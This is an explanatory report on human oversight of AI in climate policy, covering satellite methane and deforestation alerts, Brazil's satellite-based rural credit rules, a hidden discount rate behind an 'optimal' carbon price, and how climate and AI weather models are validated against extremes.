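# Human oversight of AI recommendations in climate policy: validation, verification and monitoring

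## Which climate policy decisions does AI already shape?

Human oversight of AI in climate policy means that a person examines an AI system's output before or while a government, bank or international body acts on it. The systems range from image-recognition models that search satellite pictures for gas leaks to language models, the technology behind chatbots, that summarise policy documents. Public bodies that use them usually promise that a person will decide. In a 2026 publication quoted by The Gleaner (2026), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) said that people must check and judge AI output before anyone acts on it, because AI finds patterns in historical data but lacks the grasp of context that a decision needs.

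The reviewer is the person who has to accept, change or reject an AI output. To do more than approve it, the reviewer needs evidence that the system suits the decision, a way to check the output, and information on how the system performs in use. How hard these are to provide depends on the use, but public debate tends to treat AI as a single thing. At COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, the Turkish hosts drew up a voluntary pledge in which they claimed that AI already supports climate action. Beyond Fossil Fuels, an alliance of 60 European NGOs, responded that the pledge offers no evidence of any benefit, The Irish Times reported. Both statements are too general to help a reviewer, who faces one of four different kinds of output: a detection, a forecast, an optimised option or a text.

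### What the systems produce

AI's role is best documented in detection. UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System, in full operation since 2024, uses AI to pick out likely methane plumes in satellite data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). Brazil has a similar platform for forests, MapBiomas Alerta, which collects deforestation alerts from several detection systems, including DETER, run by Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE). Software then drops alerts that overlap with known plantations and farmland or repeat earlier alerts. According to MapBiomas Alerta, a person then compares satellite images from before and after, at a resolution of about three metres, and discards false alarms, recording whether the cause was tree farming, crops or seasonal change.

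INPE's official deforestation map, Prodes, has traditionally relied on specialists who label satellite images by eye, rather than on AI. A bank officer who receives a Prodes flag is in much the same position as one who receives an algorithm's flag, because in both cases the officer sees a mark on a map but none of the work behind it. Still, the Prodes cases below are evidence about satellite flags in general, not about AI specifically.

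Forecasts cover floods, storms and failing crops. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that supplies national weather services, put an AI weather model into daily operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. Optimised options are much further from use and are so far only research. To find them, an algorithm tests many policies, such as different paths for a carbon tax, and keeps the ones that score best. It tests them in an integrated assessment model, which represents the economy, the energy system and the climate together.

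Language models write literature summaries, comparisons of climate plans and draft advice. One app offered at COP31 was advertised as able to assess countries' submissions, rate the strength of their language and group them by "areas of alignment". It is hard to find out whether delegations rely on such tools, even from the documents themselves. When The Irish Times ran the first draft of the summit's main decision through AI detectors, one rated it 87 per cent AI-written, another rated it 23 per cent, and two classified it as human-written.

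### A language model reads 192 city plans

*Mapping and Comparing Climate Equity Policy Practices Using RAG LLM-Based Semantic Analysis* (Choi, 2026) shows more clearly how such a comparison works. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to go through US cities' climate equity plans, which deal with climate change and who bears its burdens. Of 346 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, 192 had such plans, totaling 21,489 pages.

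That is too much text to give a model at once, so Choi used retrieval-augmented generation. Software split the plans into overlapping passages of 1,000 words, converted each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, and retrieved five passages for each question. The model had to answer from those passages and cite a page number, or reply that it did not know. ChatGPT also wrote the checklist of questions, which covered 20 policies, 20 strategies and 20 actions for transport and the same number for energy. The model then determined whether each city's plan contained each item.

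The system thus represents each city as a row of ones and zeros and compares cities by cosine similarity. For yes/no data, this is the number of items both cities have, divided by the square root of the product of their two totals. Two cities with eight actions each, seven of them in common, score 7/8, or 0.875. For any city, the system finds the most similar peers and lists actions that the city's plan seems to lack, with the share of peers that have adopted each one.

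Some of these recommendations are weaker than they look. For Fort Lauderdale, the top recommendation, support for energy transition efforts, appears in the plans of 60 per cent of the peer cities. The system also recommends energy education workshops and energy conservation measures, which appear in none of those plans. A recommendation that no peer city's plan includes is only an item on ChatGPT's checklist that the model did not find.

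The model may also have missed policies that are in the plans. The average plan is about 30,000 words long, and the model received roughly 5,000 of them per question, so a "no" can mean either that the city has no such policy or that the relevant passage was not retrieved. For Tampa, the model reported that page 146 had a section listing actions, but that the text supplied to it did not give the details. Choi interprets this as a sign that the plan is short on substance, but it could just as well be a retrieval failure, and the only way to tell is to check page 146.

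Choi calls the interface an analytical aid, not a decision-making tool, and does not claim it is equivalent to human auditing. The study's only accuracy figure comes from earlier work by Deng and colleagues, whose method Choi adapted. In that work, a language model found on average 79.5 per cent of the relevant policies in eight documents from Miami and Chicago. Choi's own system is still a demonstration, and Choi wants its accuracy validated before any institution deploys it.

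### From information to automatic trigger

How an AI output is used matters at least as much for oversight as what kind of output it is. It may only inform someone, it may recommend a course of action, or it may trigger a consequence without further human action.

| Output | Status in late 2026 | How close it stands to action |
|---|---|---|
| Methane alert | In operation | Information, which governments and companies can ignore |
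| AI weather forecast | In operation | Information for the forecasters who issue warnings |
| Policy path found with an integrated assessment model | Research | Recommendation |
| List of actions missing from a city's plan | Research | Recommendation |
| Deforestation alert at Brazil's development bank | In operation | Close to an automatic trigger |

Even an accurate alert can have little effect if it only provides information. Governments and companies respond to just 13 per cent of the methane alerts they receive, according to WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026).

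Deforestation alerts in Brazil have far more force, because access to credit depends on them. The national development bank, BNDES, generally refuses to finance farms where alerts point to illegal clearing. Between February 2023 and April 2026 it turned down more than R$1.1 billion in requests for this reason, according to TNOnline's *BNDES veta R$ 1,1 bi em crédito para donos de terras*. Those refusals involved 5,592 alerts, equal to about 1 per cent of all rural credit requests in the period. BNDES has said that MapBiomas data is fully automatically integrated into its lending platform, according to IstoÉ's *BNDES diz ter negado R$ 728 milhões em crédito a produtores*. That description covers the flow of data but not necessarily the refusal itself, so the system is close to an automatic trigger but may not be one.

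A national rule would extend the same idea to every bank. In December 2024 Brazil's National Monetary Council decided that banks must check satellite data such as Prodes and block rural credit even where no environmental agency has formally embargoed the land. This is a large step because a satellite alert records a loss of vegetation, and the Forest Code allows some clearing if the farmer has a permit. Agência Brasil's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026) reports that about 15 per cent of public rural credit between 2019 and 2025 went to properties with alerts for deforestation or degradation, some of it lawfully.

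Under the new rule, farmers can contest a flag after it is raised by submitting a permit, a restoration plan or a technical remote-sensing report, according to AP's *Brazilian banks to verify satellite deforestation data for rural credit* (2026). *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026* (Goulart, Rios and Ananias, 2026), written for the farm confederation CNA, therefore urged farmers to check whether the restriction applied to them. This process can correct false alarms, since farmers who lose loans have reason to complain, but it doesn't correct the system's failures to flag real clearing, because nobody complains about those.

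The rule took effect for larger properties on 1 April 2026. On 12 May the Council postponed it to January 2027 for the largest properties and January 2028 for the smallest, as Agência Brasil reported in *CMN adia bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027* (2026). In *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*, Wisentainer (2026) identified farms in the state of Mato Grosso that received subsidised credit that banks could have refused had the rule been in force.

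### In the loop and on the loop

An arrangement is human-in-the-loop if no AI output takes effect until a person approves it. The methane system works this way, since a UNEP analyst checks every flagged plume before a notice goes out. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The methane system would be human-on-the-loop if notices went out automatically and analysts could only stop or recall the bad ones.

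The Brazilian chain is harder to classify. Detection has a human in the loop, because trained analysts inspect the images before MapBiomas Alerta publishes an alert. But the analysts only decide whether vegetation has disappeared, not whether a farmer should lose a loan. If the bank's software then blocks the loan request, and officials can intervene but don't have to approve the block, the decision that matters to the farmer is at most human-on-the-loop. Saying that a system has a human in the loop is therefore not very informative unless we know which output that human approves.

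Usage also varies. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), which draws on 2019 EU guidance, defines a human in the loop as someone who gives real-time feedback to guide or correct the system. That role need not include the power to hold an output back. The paper also reserves human-on-the-loop for low-risk systems. This is reasonable advice but an awkward definition, because an institution can leave a high-risk system to run by itself, and that arrangement needs a name. The paper's further category, human-in-command, means final authority over the system as a whole. The Monetary Council exercised this kind of authority when it postponed the credit rule.

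### Two vocabularies of validation and verification

"Validation" and "verification" have different settled meanings in climate policy and software engineering. In carbon markets, where companies buy credits for emission reductions that others achieve, validation is an auditor's advance approval of a project, and verification is the later audit of its reported results. In software engineering, verification means checking whether the software meets its written requirements, and validation means checking whether it meets its users' needs. An official who hears of a "verified" forest-carbon tool might conclude that an auditor has confirmed the carbon, when programmers have only checked the software against its requirements.

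Forest monitoring organisations also use "validation" in different senses. INPE uses it for testing a whole map against sample points. For example, its *Nota sobre a acuracia dos dados Prodes* (2026) gives an overall accuracy of 94.3 per cent for the 2022 map of the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna. MapBiomas Alerta uses it for a stage in checking a single alert.

From here on, validation means gathering evidence, before use, that a system is good enough for the decision it will inform. Verification means checking that a single AI output is correct before anyone acts on it. Monitoring means measuring a system's errors, use and effects after deployment, with rules for correcting or stopping it. This report uses "specification testing" for what software engineers call verification, and "emissions verification" for what carbon auditors mean by the word.

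In these terms, MapBiomas's check of an alert is verification, and INPE's accuracy test is only part of validation. In the Atlantic Forest, an independent test on 2,084 sample points found 99 per cent accuracy for telling natural vegetation from recent clearing, and 88 per cent when the test included further classes of deforestation. The loan depends on whether the clearing was illegal, which neither figure measures.

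### What sets climate decisions apart

BNDES received more than half a million rural credit requests in a little over three years. With so many similar decisions, an auditor can draw a sample, inspect the farms and count the false alarms and misses. A government sets the height of a sea wall or a national emissions target once or rarely, and nobody can calculate an error rate from a single case. A company that receives a methane alert can send someone to look for the leak, but a minister who adopts a carbon-tax path on a model's advice will probably have left office long before anyone can tell whether the advice was good. Reviewers improve by finding out where they went wrong, and with decisions like these they mostly don't find out. The systems in use today are largely those whose outputs are easiest to check, so the evidence they provide about human review applies only partly to large one-off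 decisions.

Past data are also a less reliable guide than they used to be. Models learn from the observational record, but climate change brings more events that were rare or absent in that record, as Choi notes from the scientific literature. A difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it is called distribution shift. A reviewer's experience offers limited protection because it comes from the same past conditions.

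Climate policy also involves value judgments that no accuracy test can settle. Between April and May 2026, Brazil's Monetary Council changed its mind about how long farmers should have to adapt, although the satellite findings had not changed. Agência Brasil reported that the decision followed pressure from farm groups and came while a case by the CNA was pending before the Supreme Court. The cut-off date of 31 July 2019, after which illegal clearing counts against a borrower, is also a political choice. That date is written into a public rule, where people can debate it, whereas similar choices in a tool that compares countries' negotiating positions are built into its design. The Irish Times warned that designers whose politics are unknown could nudge countries into alliances or opposing groups.

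## When is a person in control of an AI recommendation?

If a tool's designers can settle a political question before any official sees the output, the official's approval is weak evidence of who controlled the decision. Diplomats faced the same difficulty with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Many states and campaigners agreed that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but had no detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers one that is meant to apply to civilian systems too.

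Having a person in the loop does not guarantee control. The person may be able to influence one part of a process when the morally important part lies elsewhere. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has too little information and too few options to control much. Even people with real influence over a system may use it badly if they don't know what the system can do.

### Tracking and tracing

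The account builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go outside and help someone, but can't bring himself to do it, fails the first requirement, and a person acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the people and equipment together.

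Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that if either had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. A system can have a good record and still fail this condition. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures and not in the husky ones. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A methane detector could fail in the same way if, say, most of its training images of leaks showed pale gravel around gas wells. No system tracks perfectly, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

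The account doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. They can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator's, so two officials might accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. Control also doesn't guarantee good aims, since people can be fully in control of a system that does harm.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one human somewhere in the chain of design and operation. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to pilots, who normally defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot must check beforehand, or have others check, that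 the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later cannot do it, he is responsible because of that omission. If he checked properly but an engineer had made a mistake, the engineer is responsible. Designers must also build systems that users can inspect.

Humans therefore have meaningful control when the outcome responds to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood the system and could have changed the result. A ministry's duty to check begins when it buys or commissions a model, long before the first recommendation.

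### What the reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a reviewer can do this effectively only under four conditions.

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is a comment box that nobody reads. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as real.
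- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and knows what to do about it. This need not be perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** The reviewer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the other interests involved. A conflict of roles can undermine this, for example if an agency judges the same analyst on how quickly alerts go out and on how few of them are false.

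Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together are what moral responsibility requires, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. An institution therefore can't make someone responsible just by putting their name on a form. People seem to sense this. In the drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash.

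Some measures help with one condition and harm another. Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions may make them more attentive, but if they have to write a report every time they override the system, they may stop overriding it. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting, which leaves a considerable gap for anyone who wants to turn the conditions into a rule.

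### The steps of "Keeping an Eye on AI"

The four conditions describe a good reviewer but not the organisation around the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that is meant to cover the organisation too. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Two of its twenty authors had worked on the four conditions, so it extends that work and is not an independent test of it.

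The framework separates the task that the AI system performs or assists from the oversight of that task, and divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. An organisation first identifies which layers matter for its project, and then which of them it is responsible for. It then describes the task, the system's known failures, the people involved and their authority. Finally, it sets out how people will monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene at each layer.

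For methane alerts, an analyst would look at a flagged plume, judge how likely it is to be false and how much harm a wrong notice would do, decide according to agreed guidelines, and hold the notice back if necessary. The developers would go through the same four steps over months, counting errors and retraining the system when they become too frequent. "Monitoring" in this framework covers both verification of single outputs and monitoring of the system after deployment.

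Gaube and colleagues give three preconditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. For the methane analyst they come down to questions like these:

| Precondition | Question about the analyst's job |
|---|---|
| Information is available | Can the analyst open the satellite data behind a flag, or only see the flag? |
| The person can detect the signs | Does the display make a suspicious shape easy to notice? |
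| The person interprets them correctly | Has the analyst learned which earlier detections turned out to be false? |
| The person is able to act | Does the analyst have the skill and authority to stop a notice? |
| The intervention is feasible | Is there time to stop it, and can the agency bear the cost of delay? |

The authors tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on climate policy. In the hiring example, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. This is useful, but they filled in the templates themselves and didn't measure whether organisations that use them catch more errors.

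### A minister sees one "optimal" carbon price

Suppose that a minister has to set a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. An AI system searches an integrated assessment model and returns a single figure labelled "optimal". In such calculations the price normally equals the damage that one more tonne will cause, converted into today's money. The conversion depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which future costs shrink for each year that they lie ahead. At a discount rate r, damage D that occurs in t years has a present value of

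PV = D / (1 + r)ᵗ

Damage of $100 in the year 2100, 74 years from now, is worth about $36 today at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and about $4 at 4.5 per cent. The climate science and the damage are the same in both calculations, but the lower rate gives the damage nine times as much weight. A measure that costs $20 today and would prevent the damage is worth taking only if the rate is below about 2.2 per cent, so it is worth taking at 1.4 per cent but not at 4.5 per cent.

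The choice of discount rate is partly a forecast and partly an ethical judgment. Economists often write the rate as r = δ + ηg, where g is the expected growth in consumption per person and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. δ is a discount on people's welfare simply because they live later, and the minister can't work out the right value for it from more climate data. With δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 per cent, the rate is 1.4 per cent. With δ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and g at 1.5 per cent, it is 4.5 per cent. The smaller δ makes the welfare of a person in 2100 count for 93 per cent as much as that of a person today, and the larger one makes it count for 33 per cent.

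If a minister sees only the resulting price, someone else has decided this question, perhaps a modeller who kept the default setting from an earlier study. By the standards of Sterz and colleagues, the minister has causal power because she can refuse the price, and we can assume that she is attentive and means well. But she lacks epistemic access, because she doesn't know there was a choice to make. Her causal power is also more limited than it looks, because she has no other figure to adopt if she rejects this one.

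The test for tracking is whether the price would change if the minister's reasons did. If she came to believe that later generations count equally and the system would still have produced the same price, the price doesn't track her reasons. It may track the modeller's reasons very well. Tracing also leads to the modeller, who understood the calculation and could have changed it. The arrangement could therefore satisfy both conditions of the 2018 account while leaving the wrong person in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this when they say that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant. But in a democracy the relevant people surely include those with the authority to set the price, so the discount rate has to be presented to them as a choice.

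### An analyst confirms satellite detections

The methane analyst answers a much smaller question, whether a plume is real, and can be in control of the answer. The analyst has causal power because no notice goes out without their approval. Epistemic access depends on what the screen shows. If it shows the underlying images, the analyst can check whether the software was misled by something in the background, like the snow behind the wolf, but a mark and a confidence score alone give no independent grounds for disagreeing with the software. Sterz and colleagues mention letting reviewers form their own opinion before they see the system's output, which here would mean showing the image first and the software's outline afterwards. This takes longer, but it prevents the outline from shaping what the analyst sees.

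Limited time also makes oversight difficult. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were small design workshops about exam marking, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors a satellite analyst would miss. They suggest that having to check everything can wear down a reviewer's self-control and motivation, even when the reviewer has all the necessary power.

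The analyst can reject false alarms but can't catch plumes that the software misses, because they never appear on the screen. The analyst also doesn't control the consequences of an alert. If a Brazilian bank refuses a loan because of a deforestation alert, it can't claim that the analyst who checked the alert controlled the refusal.

### A drought payout with no one present

Some governments buy drought insurance that pays out when a model calculates from weather data that losses exceed an agreed level. Sterz and colleagues define human oversight as supervision by at least one person, so if the payment goes through automatically and nobody reviews it, there is no human oversight at the moment of payment.

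On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the payout can still be under meaningful human control. The officials and the insurer set the trigger in advance, and their reason was to release money before people went hungry. The system tracks that reason if it pays when harvests fail and would not have paid if they had been good. The outcome traces back to the officials who accepted the trigger if they understood it and could have insisted on a different one. Leaving out human approval of each payment may even serve their purpose, because an official who must approve a payment can delay it or steer it towards a favoured district.

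The trigger responds to modelled crop losses, which can differ from the real ones. Malawi's government discovered this after the drought of 2015–16, when the model at first indicated that no payout was due. Because nobody reviews or signs the payout before it is made, control depends on how well people tested the trigger beforehand and whether they can contest the result afterwards. If they tested it well, they may have more control over the payout than the minister has over her carbon price, even though she signs that decision.

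### Can AI remove options before the debate begins?

The hidden discount rate is one example of a wider concern. *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025) argues that AI can narrow the options for climate policy before deliberation starts. AI systems need machine-readable data, so they tend to leave out knowledge that is hard to quantify. For example, farming software that optimises yields and carbon storage may displace inherited practices that benefit the wider ecosystem. The weights that an algorithm gives to competing goals are political, but the public can't debate them if they are hidden. Models also inherit the assumptions in their data. Integrated assessment models already help to determine which places to adapt and which to abandon, and critics say they treat flood risk unevenly along lines of race and vulnerability.

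Machen and Pearce also expect fewer people to be able to object. They report seeing influence shift from physicists and field ecologists to modellers and statisticians, and expect AI to shift it further. Responsibility is spread over many developers, suppliers and users, which makes it harder to trace.

They particularly criticize the promise that an algorithm can find "Pareto-optimal" policies and so avoid political conflict. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Suppose a ministry scores three policies from 0 to 10 on cutting emissions and on protecting poor households. Policy A scores 9 and 3, policy B scores 3 and 9, and policy C scores 5 and 5. All three are Pareto-optimal. If software ranks them by a weighted average of the two scores, A wins when emissions get more weight and B wins when households do. C can't win under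 any weights, because its average is always 5 and either A or B always averages at least 6. But a minister who won't accept a score below 4 on either goal would choose C, which a report listing only the winners would leave out.

In this example, the loss occurs when someone reduces the set of good policies to a single answer, not during the search. People did this long before AI. A civil servant who sends a minister three options has already discarded others, and conventional models also use discount rates that ministers never see. Machen and Pearce accept much of this, noting that integrated assessment models already shape decisions and that experts can damage the legitimacy of public consultations by offering too few options.

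An AI algorithm can also test thousands of carbon-tax paths in the time an analyst might take to test five, and it may find a good one that nobody had considered. But it can search only the policies that the model can represent. If the model includes carbon taxes but not grants for home insulation, the algorithm can't recommend the grants, however many runs it does. Choi's comparison of US city plans has the same limitation, since it can suggest only what is on its checklist.

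To find out which effect is larger in practice, researchers would have to compare the options that reach ministers with and without AI. Machen and Pearce don't attempt this comparison. They anticipate problems and mention that officials in Tokyo use ChatGPT to prepare policy, but they don't show that any option disappeared as a result.

A person's control over a recommendation depends partly on the kind of AI that made it. The weights an optimiser gives to different objectives are numbers in a file, so an official can in principle inspect them more easily than an adviser's unspoken preferences. A language model that ranks options has no such list of weights, and someone also has to verify any explanation it writes afterwards.

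Machen and Pearce conclude with four principles:

1. Develop AI for particular fields and treat it as one source of knowledge among many.
2. Place its findings within strong expert and public debate, in which opposing positions count as legitimate.
3. Let experts and lay people deliberate on the choices inside the system, including the values that its designers have built in.
4. Give proper weight to knowledge that is hard to quantify.

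The third would have helped our minister most, because it brings the discount rate into the open before anyone calculates a price.

### What a recommendation has to show

The principles cover who takes part and when, but not what should be on the page the minister reads. The carbon-price example gives a fairly definite answer to that question.

The page should list the rejected alternatives and give the reason each was rejected. A specialist can check whether an option was worse on every goal. If an option was rejected because of the weights given to the goals, as policy C was, the minister should be able to reconsider it. The page should also name the options that the model could not represent, since the system never tested them.

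An AI recommendation should state the weights behind it, including those that look like technical settings, and who chose them. The most useful figure is often the point at which the recommendation changes. A minister learns much more from "This measure is worth taking if the discount rate is below 2.2 per cent" than from a verdict alone, and she can understand it without knowing how the model works.

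The page also needs to show uncertainty separately from disagreement about values. Research can improve a forecast of growth, but it can't settle how much the welfare of future people should count. If the page gives only a range of $4 to $36, a minister may mistake the whole range for scientific uncertainty and pick the midpoint, $20. That figure corresponds to a discount rate of 2.2 per cent, which perhaps nobody has argued for.

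This information gives the minister epistemic access, but she also needs the time and authority to have the calculation rerun with other weights. Even then, she may not use the information well. Gaube and colleagues warn that transparency and explanations don't guarantee understanding, and experiments on reviewers often confirm this. A ministry can take this much care over a carbon price that it sets once every few years, but it can't produce and read such a page for each of half a million loan requests. For those requests, officials have to settle the alternatives and the weights once, when they write the rule, much as they would for a drought trigger.

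## How can a model be validated when the outcome lies decades away?

Officials who set a rule in advance need a reason to trust the model behind it. They can check deforestation alerts by sending inspectors to a sample of farms, and engineers can test a methane detector on known leaks. A carbon price meant to limit damage in 2100 cannot be tested this way. The evidence for it has to come from the past, other models and experts, and there is a well-known argument that such evidence can never amount to proof.

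### Confirmed but never proved

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. It calls such proof "verification", meaning proof of a whole model rather than a check on one output. Proof is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. In the paper's example, a writer promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the writer's mother has died, and a visitor who finds the house empty could think the promise was false. The promise was sincere but incomplete, and models of the climate or of groundwater are always incomplete in the same way. Modellers know many of the inputs only roughly, and even their measurements depend on assumptions.

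A correct prediction doesn't prove that a model is right, because different models can produce the same output and two errors inside one model can cancel out. Suppose an emissions model overstates economic growth by one percentage point a year, and also overstates by one point how fast emissions per unit of GDP fall. Its results will match past emissions almost perfectly, but a minister who uses it to judge a subsidy for clean technology will be relying on that second, wrong estimate.

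Small errors also grow over time. If a model's annual growth rate for emissions is half a percentage point too high, its projection is 5 per cent too high after ten years, which noise in the data could easily hide. By 2100 the projection is about 45 per cent too high.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model to a degree. The more observations agree with it, and the more varied they are, the more probable it is that the model has no serious flaw.

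### Good enough for which decision?

Simulation modellers usually reply that validation was only ever supposed to show that a model is good enough for a stated purpose, not that it is true. Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, noted that some authors call validation essential and others call it impossible. They disagree partly about what the word means. Oreskes and colleagues were objecting to definitions like one from the US Department of Energy, under which validation determines that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Fitness for purpose is a weaker standard, which a model can meet while being wrong about a good deal.

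Validation has to begin with the decision the model will inform, and it doesn't automatically carry over to another decision. For example, a model might project 65 centimetres of sea level rise with an error of 20 centimetres. That error doesn't matter if the same sea wall height is best for any rise between 40 and 90 centimetres. If the best height changes at 70 centimetres, the model isn't good enough.

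I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it doesn't remove the original difficulty.

Someone still has to estimate how large the error will be in 2100, and that estimate is open to the same objections as the model. The reply does provide a way to tell which errors matter and how much accuracy is enough.

Testing a model against its specification is a separate task, and it can sometimes provide proof. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the purely mathematical parts of a model are closed systems. A programmer can show that the software turns $100 of damage in 2100 into about $36 today at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. If it returns $4, there is a bug or someone has entered the wrong rate. But software that passes every such test may still start from a badly wrong damage figure. When a supplier says that a climate model is "fully tested", an official should ask whether the tests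 compared it with its specification or with the real world.

### Six tests that don't need the future

The most common test is to hold out later years. Developers fit the model to data up to, for example, 2017, freeze it, run it on the following years and compare its errors with those of a simpler method. This shows whether the model stays accurate in conditions slightly different from those it learned from, but provides little evidence about its accuracy in 2060. The test also fails if developers use the held-out years to adjust the model. Oreskes and colleagues describe hydrologists who tuned a model on one part of their data and tested it on the other. The second fit was usually poor, so they tuned the model again, which made the test part of the tuning. A reviewer should therefore ask how often the developers adjusted the model after looking at the held-out years.

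Developers can also train a model without data from a whole region, such as South Asia, and then test it there. This is a much harder test than leaving out scattered points, which have near-identical neighbours in the training data. It shows whether relationships learned in one climate carry over to another, which is perhaps the closest present-day substitute for testing in a changed climate. The substitute is imperfect because every region today has roughly the same level of carbon dioxide.

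Hindcasting means starting a model at a past date with the information available then, running it to the present and comparing the result with what happened. For a model that projects decades ahead, this is the only test against real events on the right timescale. However, modellers already know what happened, and there is only one history to compare with, so thirty years of the world economy are closer to one test than to thirty. If the model did not project a fall in the price of solar panels, it may have been wrong, or the fall may have been an unlikely outcome.

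An AI model's long-range projections can be tested against a physical climate model's simulation of the future. Testers train the AI on simulated data for 1980–2020 and compare its output with the same simulation's results for 2080–2100. This can expose a failure to extrapolate, but a pass shows only that the AI agrees with the physical model, which may itself be wrong. The test matters most for downscaling, which adds local detail to coarse global projections. In the blog post *AI/ML climate magic?*, the climate scientist rasmus (2026) considers unrepresentative training data the biggest problem in downscaling, because the data come from a cooler climate than the one the model has to describe. The post recommends using AI alongside older statistical methods. Because the two rest on different assumptions, agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two AI models trained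 on the same records.

In a stress test, researchers run a model on events more extreme than those on record. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) shows one way to create such events. Hakim and Agrawal used an AI weather model to search for small changes in the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, that would make it far more dangerous. The altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. A stress test can show how a flood model or an evacuation plan fails, but not how often such a storm will occur, and its realism is limited by that of the model used to create the storm.

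Experts can review assumptions that no data set can test, such as the choice of discount rate or the omission of a policy or process. Their review doesn't yield an error rate, and experts who trained on the same family of models may overlook the same things.

### AI weather models outside their training range

Weather forecasting offers the best evidence on how AI behaves in unfamiliar conditions, because outcomes arrive within days and there are thousands of cases. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment. The researchers trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. A control version lost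 the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. The full set of 25 models included two further versions for single ocean basins, and each version was trained five times.

They then tested these models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The full and control versions forecast the storms fairly well. The version trained without strong storms barely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals, and when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet it forecast ordinary global weather about as accurately as the others did. An official who looked only at average accuracy would not have known that the model would miss the worst storms.

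The regional versions did better. Models trained on strong storms in the Atlantic but not the Western Pacific did forecast intensification in the Western Pacific, and for 3 of the 13 storms there they performed about as well as the full version. So the model could transfer what it had learned between oceans, but couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on events in 2020 that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017. They counted each grid cell and time separately, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Across all weather, most of the AI models beat HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But on the record-breaking events, HRES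 beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every forecast length. The AI errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the old record. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

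### The 2026 challenge

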